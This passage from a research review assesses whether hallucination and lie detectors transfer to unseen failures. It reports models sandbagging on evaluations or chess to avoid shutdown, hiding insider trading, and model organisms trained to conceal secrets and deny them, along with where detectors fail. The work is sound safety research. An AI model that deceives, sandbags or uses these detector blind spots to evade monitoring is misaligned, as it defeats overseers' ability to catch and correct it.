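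Their scoring was also generous. They counted a probe's AUROC of 0.3 on a new dataset as 0.7, because reversed scores still carry information. That is reasonable for studying what models represent, but someone who runs a detector on an unseen kind of failure has no labels to check whether the scores are reversed.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to improve transfer by changing what the probe learns to predict. They had a model answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. The semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0, while five that mean "Naples" and five that mean "Rome" give about 0.69. They then trained a linear probe to predict from one set of activations whether the entropy was high or low. Training requires no correctness labels, and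 the trained probe needs only one answer.

These probes generalised better to unseen question sets than probes trained on correctness, although drawing the ten answers each time worked better still. Kossen and colleagues argue that a model's activations should represent its uncertainty more directly than truth, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while truth depends on the outside world. But all four question sets asked for facts, so this mostly tested the probes on new topics. Even a probe that transfers well between question sets can still miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model answers "Naples" ten times when asked for the capital of France, the entropy is 0, and the probe learns to treat the answer as safe.

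### From invented names to faulty reasoning

The best evidence for transfer between kinds of hallucination comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, whose probes score each name, date or citation in a long answer. To make the training labels, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every such entity. On texts with planted errors, this procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so the labels are fairly noisy. The table gives results for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, with recall measured at a 10% false-positive rate.

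| Test data | What differs from training | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | New questions only | 0.867 | 65% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 0.873 | 65% |
| MATH | Wrong solutions to maths problems | 0.864 | 69% |

The probe's performance did not drop on medical text and barely dropped on maths. The maths errors were a different kind of hallucination from those in training, since the training labels marked invented entities and a wrong solution usually contains none. The paper suggests that the probe may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

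Two details weaken that reading. A maths solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions have more chances to score high, and they may also be wrong more often. The probe also did not consistently beat semantic entropy, which needs no labelled failures. On maths it scored clearly higher for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.864 against 0.793) but slightly lower for Llama-3.1-8B (0.845 against 0.852). So for the smaller model, training on invented entities gave no advantage over measuring uncertainty directly, much as Orgad and colleagues found with output probabilities.

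Answer length mattered more than topic. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how much short data they had. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below short-trained probes when tested on short answers. A developer who can afford to label only one format should apparently choose long answers, although they cost more to label.

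The probes don't specifically target false relations between real entities or answers that contradict a supplied text. Both kinds of error are common, and the maths result doesn't show how well the probes would detect them. Of the errors the probes do target, the best version found only about 70%, while wrongly flagging one in ten correct entities. Obeso and colleagues judge this too unreliable for production use.

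### Held-out tests from 2026

Later work suggests that model size isn't the main reason for the weak transfer, although most of these experiments used small models that are now old. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and repeated the main comparisons on eleven other open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In four of its six datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a measure of similarity between the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model's internal states. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

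DRIFT learns from how activations change between upper layers. Trained and tested on HaluBench, a question-answering dataset, it averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, and scores were only slightly higher for larger models. In the transfer test, which used only Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. Transfer between two datasets sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, while one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

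Activations carry a fairly strong signal of unsupported content in RAGTruth when a detector has trained on the same tasks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used the activations of a separate model run on the finished response and reached 0.894. Scoring each of the three tasks separately and averaging the results, which removes any benefit from telling the tasks apart, lowered this only to 0.859. Hussain and Kantarcioglu go too far in describing RAGTruth as unsolved for methods that use activations. Nearly all of their methods scored close to 0.5, but they used only 500 responses, about 100 of them for testing, and so trained on much less of the dataset than *Grounding Probes* did.

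Detectors still perform unevenly on datasets left out of their training. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. Neither its new method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred reliably, and the paper suggests that differences in answer format and error type explain this. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tested detectors on finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, leaving out one dataset at a time. Its main detector scored from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on which dataset was left out. A second detector, trained as the main detector's "student", scored as much as 0.40 lower.

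A detector can also fail when the model changes, even if the failures stay the same. *CHORD* (2026) left out whole families of models and found that earlier supervised methods often scored close to chance on the missing family. But the entity probes' scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text from other models. In that experiment, each probe stayed attached to the model it was trained on, and that model read the other models' text. A probe moved to a different model has to work with activations that may be organised quite differently. A company that replaces its main model could therefore keep the old one to read the new one's text, though it would have to run both.

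### From manufactured errors to real ones

When real examples of a failure are scarce, developers can create synthetic ones. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on image restoration, in which a model turns a low-quality scan into a sharp one and may add brain structures that aren't there. Their system adds two kinds of error to brain scans. Intrinsic errors conflict with the original low-quality scan. Extrinsic errors are consistent with that scan but differ from the true anatomy, which it doesn't fully show.

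A detector trained on 4,350 synthetic images, including clean images and examples of both intrinsic and extrinsic errors, had an AUROC of 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones on synthetic test images. On 300 real outputs from three restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73.

Both kinds were in the training data, so the only change was from synthetic to real errors. The resulting drop in score depends on the mixture of real errors. An equal mixture of the two synthetic kinds would score 0.84, which makes the drop 0.11. If the real errors were nearly all extrinsic, the drop would be only 0.04. The human labels add further doubt. Two experts who marked errors on 50 images agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test on real outputs used simpler labels for whole images, but if those were similarly unreliable, even a perfect detector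 would have scored well below 1.

Deliberately generated errors may also differ from what was intended. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes about 454 attempts to generate each of nine kinds of error in answers to financial questions. A separate check confirmed a hallucination in every attempt at the easiest kind, but in only 66% of attempts at the hardest. The study's detector was right 80.2% of the time about whether an answer was hallucinated, but only 44.7% of the time about which kind of error it contained.

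### Why scores from different benchmarks don't line up

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed hallucination benchmarks and found that they differ in where the errors come from, which kinds the labels distinguish, and how much text each label covers. All three differences affect what a transfer experiment measures.

Errors can arise naturally while a model does its task, or researchers can provoke them, for instance by withholding a document that the model needs. Researchers can also add errors to the text deliberately, but a detector that does well on these may have learned to recognize the habits of the person or model that wrote them. Datasets also differ in whether they label the kind of error. HaluEval labels each answer only as hallucinated or not, so an invented name and an invalid inference get the same label. RAGTruth separates contradictions from unsupported additions,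 and obvious cases from subtle ones. A researcher needs labels like RAGTruth's to leave out one kind of error and train on the rest.

A detector's score depends partly on whether a benchmark labels characters, words, sentences or whole responses. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and the metric that goes with it. They also tested an extreme case on their own metric, which gives credit for any prediction inside a marked passage. Predicting one character per passage earned a perfect score while covering 3.1% of the marked text. They recommend reporting this metric together with a measure of overlap.

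A lower score on a second benchmark may therefore mean that the detector failed on new errors, that the two benchmarks define their labels differently, or that the second task is harder for any detector. Common test conditions remove some of this ambiguity, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) provides shared code and groups its datasets by scenario for that purpose. Training a second detector on the new benchmark also helps, because its score is a realistic estimate of the best result to expect there. Dubanowska and colleagues' probe, trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.281 lower on SQuAD than on RAGTruth. A detector trained on SQuAD scored 0.686 there, so 0.109 of the drop reflects a harder benchmark and the other 0.172 comes from training on RAGTruth instead of SQuAD.

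## Experiments on unseen kinds of lie

Different kinds of lie may share something that different kinds of hallucination don't. In any lie, the model has some record of the truth but produces something else, so a detector might learn to recognise that conflict from a few simple examples. The strongest evidence for this comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a probe on plain instructions to be honest or dishonest and then tested it on much more elaborate deception. In one test, a model traded on inside information and hid that it had done so. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues, in later work that built on this, report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in such settings.

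### Training on instructed dishonesty

Each training pair combines one factual statement with two instructions to the model, one to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and one to pretend to be a dishonest person doing the same. The researchers insert the same text as the model's reply in both cases, for example a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the". They discard the activations for the last five tokens, so the part they use stops before it is clear whether the sentence will end in "largest" or "smallest". They train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to predict which instruction the model received.

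Because the words of the reply are identical, the probe can't rely on recognising false sentences and has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model. That might be something like an intention to deceive, but it might also be a sign that the prompt mentions dishonesty or that the reply doesn't fit the instruction. The training pairs don't rule out either alternative. When von Klinski and colleagues re-tested the probe on answers that models had written themselves, its AUROC was 0.862. It fell to 0.170 on data where true answers tended to disobey the instruction and false answers tended to follow it, which means the probe usually ranked the true answers as more deceptive.

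In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify their work had an AUROC of 0.979. But it caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

A more basic worry is that nobody tells a model to lie in the situations that matter most. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. Instructed prompts also told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had.

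A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. The 0.918 is slightly inflated because it is the best result from several choices of which tokens to read. Within the spontaneous data, a probe that read only the end of the prompt scored 0.604, so most of the signal must have come from the reply. The probe trained on instructed lies was therefore probably not just recognising suspicious prompts.

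Distinguishing types of lie was much harder. Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to separate fabrications, omissions and honest replies. It correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests two reasons why spontaneous lies made better training data. They may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find more obvious ones. Their labels were also noisier, which may have made the probe less reliant on details of the setting. In either case, developers would benefit from including some spontaneous lies in training, but these are harder to collect. The model rarely fabricated anything unless instructed to, and Luikham dropped a planned third category, distortion, because it was so hard to produce.

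### Holding out half the kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They built 12 settings that pressured models to lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. To establish what a model believed, they first asked it a question in a neutral context. They then asked again while putting the model under pressure, such as with a role to play or a threat, and treated a contradictory answer as a candidate lie. They followed up with "Are you sure?" to test whether the model would stand by its answer. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full background information, which changed about 25% of the labels.

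The settings are quite different. In one, the model represents a celebrity family and denies a relative's criminal conviction, which it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, it learns that a chess rating above 1,200 will lead to its permanent shutdown, and then picks a worse move. In a third, the model sees multiple-choice examples in which a star marks the correct answer, followed by a question in which the star marks a wrong one. If the model picks the wrong answer and justifies it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star, the researchers count the explanation as a lie. Other settings test sycophancy, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

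The team chose to train Gemma 3 models, which had plenty of room for improvement. They fine-tuned each model to read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer with a single letter. Each training run used about 5,000 examples covering half the types of lie, and the team tested the trained model on both halves.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others despite more training. Asking an untrained model worked almost as well on those.

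Some detectors did transfer. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms, and one trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII pictures also worked well on models that hid their ability to play chess. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

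#### Adding more kinds of lie

Combining several types of lie in training didn't improve detection of unseen types. The detector improved only on types it had seen, mostly within the first 400 examples. This may be because a large model can learn a separate rule for each type, for instance that agreeing with the user is suspicious in one setting and denying an ability is suspicious in another. Together, these rules fit a varied training set as well as a general rule would, so variety alone doesn't force the model to find what lies have in common.

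In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same with probes. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, then tested them on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from open models. The mixture was not the best training data for any of the four sets. On one set, where models falsely deny knowing how to do something dangerous, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19. A new probe trained on part of that set reached about 0.95 on the rest, so the activations contained a usable signal.

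Moustafa and colleagues infer that models represent a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes had learned to respond to confident factual claims, since a false "I don't know" contains fewer of those than an honest answer does.

Training on more examples of one type of lie can also make a detector slightly worse at catching other types. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes on up to 3,000 transcripts in which a model had been told to give false answers. Scores on other types of lie held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then began to fall, while scores on the training type kept rising. The loss was small, at 0.015 to 0.028 on average, but a developer who tested only on the training type would see no reason to stop adding examples. Detectors that used summaries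 of the model's output probabilities showed no comparable decline, perhaps because the summaries contain less detail about any one type.

Training on every type of lie at once works much better. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including facts, logic and events in fiction. The probes transferred well among the five and to most existing tests of honesty, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. After the team added sycophantic lies and every other kind to the training data, a single linear probe did well on all of them. This result shows that one rule can fit many kinds of lie, but not how to find that rule when one kind is missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

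#### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest, first, that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In the star setting, the star determines the choice, but the explanation is based on the question's content, and the process that writes it may not detect the star's influence. A model trained to report such lies would then lack the information it needs to do so. This fits the finding that detectors often failed to flag unfaithful explanations even after training on them. It doesn't explain why factual lies and role-play failed to transfer, since a model can check either against information it has.

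The other two explanations draw on doubts Smith and colleagues have raised about whether such answers are really lies. First, a model may give in to a user by reflex. GPT-5's review overturned 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own, and this supports the explanation for that category. Second, a role may change the model's beliefs, so that a detector trained on the contradictions learns to spot a change of context.

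Random labelling errors alone can't explain the gap. With equal numbers of lies and truths, if a share r of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 1 − r. A score of 0.95 on the trained types therefore means that at most about 5% of those labels were randomly wrong, while the unseen types would need error rates of at least 25% to bring a perfect detector down to 0.75. Consistent errors are a more serious possibility. If GPT-5 misjudged each setting in a different way, a detector could learn the errors in the settings it was trained on, which would raise its score there but not elsewhere.

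#### Simply asking a larger model

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training on lies. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models did little better than chance. Models of every size did better when the prompt asked whether another AI had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suspect that a model playing a role tends to stay in character, and that asking about another AI avoids this problem. They also tried fine-tuning the largest model, but its scores with prompts alone were already too high for them to measure an improvement.

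This is the team's best result, and it suggests that general ability to read a transcript helps more than a few thousand labelled lies. Two features of the experiment make the result somewhat less convincing. First, another language model, GPT-5, set the final labels. When the team compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on ten or fewer examples per category, the two agreed on between 60% and 100% of them, so Qwen's near-perfect score may partly reflect two language models reading transcripts in the same way. Second, some of the debate settings contained an explicit instruction to lie, which makes those lies easier for a judge that can read the instruction to find than lies that leave no trace in the transcript.

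### One detector for each threat

Natarajan and colleagues draw a different lesson from uneven transfer, arguing that developers should decide which forms of deception they fear and build a detector for each. The wording of the training instruction had mattered far more than anything else they varied, so they kept the facts fixed and wrote new pairs of instructions with the help of a language model. Sixteen pairs targeted particular types of deception. For dishonesty under pressure, for example, the dishonest instruction was "Give the more favorable or convenient answer, even if it's not accurate." Another 34 pairs varied the general wording, and seven were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking.

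Switching from the standard probe to the best single one raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. The team chose that probe using 50 examples from each of three of the ten datasets, and left those examples out of the final test. Even this small gain therefore depended on having labelled examples of some of the deception in the test.

Part of the 0.797 ceiling is probably luck, because the team picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after the test. One of the ten datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, and at that size an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.13 better than it was. The true effect is smaller, because probes tested on the same examples share much of their error, and most of the datasets are larger.

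Luck isn't the whole explanation, because particular probes do suit particular datasets. Natarajan and colleagues also split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But a developer who has the labelled examples needed to choose a probe would do better to train on them directly, which gave nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten datasets.

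Targeted instructions are therefore most useful when a developer can name a threat but has no examples of it. To test this, the team told the model to carry out each of the 16 types of deception, in different words from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types, but it ranked among the top three probes on only eight. For some types, including evasion and forgery, many probes did well. Much of what the probes learned seems to be a general signal of instructed deception.

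In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a spokesperson for Boeing. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, and the model truthfully says yes. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe flags honest answers when the role calls for a lie, which agrees with von Klinski and colleagues' result on true answers that disobeyed instructions.

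Using a separate detector for each threat makes sense for threats that have been named, but it increases false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged a different 1% of harmless replies, together they would flag 16%. In practice their alarms would overlap, since scores from six of the probes had an average correlation of 0.85, but that overlap means developers need fewer than 16 probes. Separate detectors don't protect against a form of deception that nobody has thought to name, because nobody can write the instruction for it.

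### Misleading with true statements

Before testing his probes on misleading truths, Berger checked that models can deceive this way. He offered three models a choice of an honest answer, a lie and a true but misleading answer, and asked them to mislead without saying anything false. After seeing two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading truth 74 times out of 97, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B only 22 times.

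He trained his first set of probes on isolated true and false sentences, and a second set on the same sentences, each preceded by a suitable question. The training data still contained no misleading truths, but the results changed considerably. The table shows the share of each type of answer that the probes flagged.

| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
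| Llama, sentences alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, with questions | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, sentences alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, with questions | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, sentences alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, with questions | 65% | 82% | 19% |

For Llama and Gemma, adding questions to the training data made the probes better at catching misleading truths and less likely to flag honest answers, and the probes still caught as many lies or almost as many. This change of format helped more than adding new types of lie did for Hopkins and colleagues.

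Berger suggests that the second set of probes may have picked up something about the purpose of an answer as well as its truth. But the probes may just have learned to flag answers that don't fit the question, since the false sentences in training were also poor answers. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is true but irrelevant. Scoring answers that are irrelevant but not misleading would help separate the two explanations. A person also wrote all the answers in advance and the models only processed them, so the probes were tested on how a model represents a misleading answer, not on a decision to mislead.

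### Why the results disagree

A detector can look perfect if every lie in training and testing is prompted in the same way. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about geography and tested it on lies about science and history. It scored 1.00 on both, and training and testing on every other combination of the three subjects gave the same result. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that recognised the invitation would get the same score without detecting lies.

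Nyoma points this out and then tries a new script, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. These probes represented activations differently, by their similarity to 48 neutral prompts, so the drop from 1.00 isn't purely the effect of the new script. A length check also raised doubts about transfer between families. Lie prompts were longer than honest ones, and when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, one pairing fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The padding disturbed that model's activations, so it's unclear whether the score fell because the length difference was gone or because of the padding itself.

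The table puts the main results in rough order of novelty. Berger's figures are for Llama and are calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts above.

| Study | Change from training to test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nyoma | New subjects, same script | 1.00 |
| Nyoma | New script, same model family | 0.87 |
| Luikham | Instructed lies to lies under an incentive | 0.92 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Instructed pairs to insider trading and sandbagging | Above 0.96 |
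| Natarajan and colleagues | Instructed pairs to ten datasets | 0.69 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Half the types of lie to the other half | 0.70–0.75 |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Instructed false answers to other types | 0.67 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements to sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Berger | False sentences to misleading truths | 0.65 |
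| Berger | The same, with questions added | 0.84 |

Detectors handle new subjects easily, but beyond that their scores don't fall steadily as the lies become less familiar. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did better on elaborate deception than Nyoma's did on a second game, and Natarajan and colleagues got a much lower average with the same kind of training pairs. Differences in test setup probably explain much of this.

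Probe scores seem to depend most on whether the test prompt tells the model to deceive. The standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on lies told under pressure. Goyal, Cen and Ho saw a similar pattern with Llama. Their probe's score fell by only 0.18 on the same game, where the prompt can also tell the model to lie, but by 0.49 when models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. Probes trained on instructed lies may partly be detecting the instruction.

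Scores also depend on the honest examples. If lies and honest answers come from different prompts, as in Nyoma's experiments, a detector can use any difference between the prompts. Ying and colleagues prevented this for sycophancy by pairing examples with the same question and the same description of the user, changing only which answer the user preferred and what the model replied. Their probes did little better than chance. Luikham's result is the main evidence to the contrary, because transfer was strong even though the spontaneous lies and honest replies both came from scenarios with an incentive to deceive. But the prompt always stated the fact that the model then hid or contradicted, so a probe could have learned to detect a mismatch between prompt and reply. That would be useful in practice but wouldn't help with lies about things the prompt doesn't mention.

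The choice of model also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe detected sandbagging almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the version Natarajan and colleagues built for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.518, close to guessing. Larger models may represent deception more clearly, but size can't be the only cause, because Goyal, Cen and Ho still found weak transfer in models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Within a single 70-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues' probes worked on most honesty tests but failed on sycophancy.

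Finally, the detectors differ. Hopkins and colleagues retrained a whole model to answer a question about its honesty, and such a model can memorise the features of each setting far more easily than a linear probe can. They note that methods based on a model's internal representations might generalise better. The weak results from probes in other studies suggest that switching methods wouldn't be enough. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported a median AUROC of 0.94 on models trained to lie, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues.

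## Tests on models trained to lie

Most of the lies in the experiments above came from instructions, role-play or pressure in the prompt. Safety researchers worry more about a capable model that acquires a hidden aim during training and lies to protect it without being prompted. Few verified examples of this exist, so it would be a new kind of failure for any detector built today. Detectors already seem to do worse when nobody asks for the lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the detector could barely separate spontaneous lies from truthful answers, even when each lie was compared with a truthful response to the same example.

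Researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to show a known bad behaviour. Because they chose the behaviour, they know what the model is hiding, or at least what they meant it to hide.

### Building models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made 13 organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours. For example, one assumes its user is a woman, another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages, and a third invents citations about AI safety. Each organism writes about its hidden behaviour in its private reasoning, then denies it in its answer.

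To train an organism, the team wrote a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described the secret and told the model to deny it. They ran an ordinary Qwen model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, mixed with some trivia, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts. They then trained the model on the transcripts with the prompt removed, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

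A model trained like this might just repeat the denial without believing anything different. The team therefore asked questions that depended on the secret without mentioning it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the word for "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. A similar organism from earlier research did so 49% of the time, and another, trained to treat its user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. On 94% of maths questions unlike those in their training, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

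Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. When asked about four hidden traits that nobody had trained into it, it claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. If a model claims traits it doesn't have, its denials are weak evidence too.

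### How four detectors performed

The team tested four detectors. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which is trained on examples of a model following instructions to be honest or dishonest. For the second, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, the team asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer and looked for a pattern in how strongly it favoured "yes" on each. For the third, their own Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had lied and read its activations at the one-word reply. The fourth was the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, which could read the private reasoning but not the system prompt.

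The first test of the detectors was on prompted lies, using about 5,000 trivia answers from each of 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The prompts included 64 that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying for various reasons. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. A detector that guesses at random or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The table shows balanced accuracy on the varied prompted lies, on prompted versions of the two gender secrets (that the user is a woman, or a man), and on the trained organisms.

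| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Prompted gender secrets | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |

The figures for varied lies and trained organisms are medians. The judge's 0.95 is calculated from the paper's scores for individual models.

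A test with prompted gender secrets helps to explain the failures. The team gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt describing each secret, with no extra training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance on these prompted versions, so they seem unable to detect this type of lie, whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted versions, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop. The team trained the probes separately on each organism, so the drop can't be due to an out-of-date probe. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents its lie, or it may have produced a denial that doesn't reflect a real belief. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only two of the seven behaviours.

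The Did-You-Lie probe's advantage over the Goldowsky-Dill probe on the organisms is also smaller than it appears. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked answers about equally well. The difference in balanced accuracy comes mainly from their thresholds. The team set both thresholds using everyday instructions, and the Did-You-Lie threshold worked better on the organisms.

The test favored the judge because the team discarded any transcript in which the organism's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge could therefore read about that belief in every remaining lie, so its score of 0.82 doesn't show how it would do with a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning. Results on the prompted lies suggest it might do worse. The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, but 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with the same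 score on a general index of ability.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results from probes that read several layers and were trained on far more varied data. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one new one, with the reasoning removed. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender secrets, and 0.63 on the maths organism. This suggests that limited training data and simple probes caused much of the earlier failure. But a simpler method, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", did about as well across the eight organisms. These organisms deny their secrets, but their probabilities still shift measurably towards admitting them, which may not be true of a model that had learned to conceal something under greater pressure.

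### Reflex, role or changed belief

All these scores depend on labels marking when a model is lying. Smith and colleagues describe three ways a model can produce a false statement without intending to deceive.

A false answer from a model trained to lie may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. More complicated behaviour can also be ambiguous. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a decision-maker that was biased against some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries more critically. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit that earned rewards.

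The model may also be playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the honesty test MASK in which a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

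Finally, Gemini may have been sincere when it said it was Qwen, a rival model, because the prompt may have changed what it believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very hard to get the model to say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK roles.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a model sincerely believes a false statement, the test counts it as a miss when the detector doesn't flag that statement. If the detector has only learned to recognise role-play, the test may still count its flags as successes. Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't remove the problem, since training may change what the model says without changing its beliefs.

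Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe's low score on the maths organism may be correct, because the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. When they added an example of its deliberate mistakes to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example was also evidence against the organism's denial, and their probes had trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the score may have risen only because the lie had become more like the training data. Their explanation also weakens the case for treating written reasoning as proof of belief, since they had kept only denials whose reasoning a monitor flagged as lying. If researchers can explain any miss by saying that the model didn't hold the belief, no test can show that a detector has failed. They need separate evidence of the belief, such as the French translations.

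### Why test sets favour detectable lies

Researchers can include a lie in a test set only if they already have a way to prove that the model believes otherwise. The evidence might come from the model's reasoning, its behaviour in other situations, its activations or its training.

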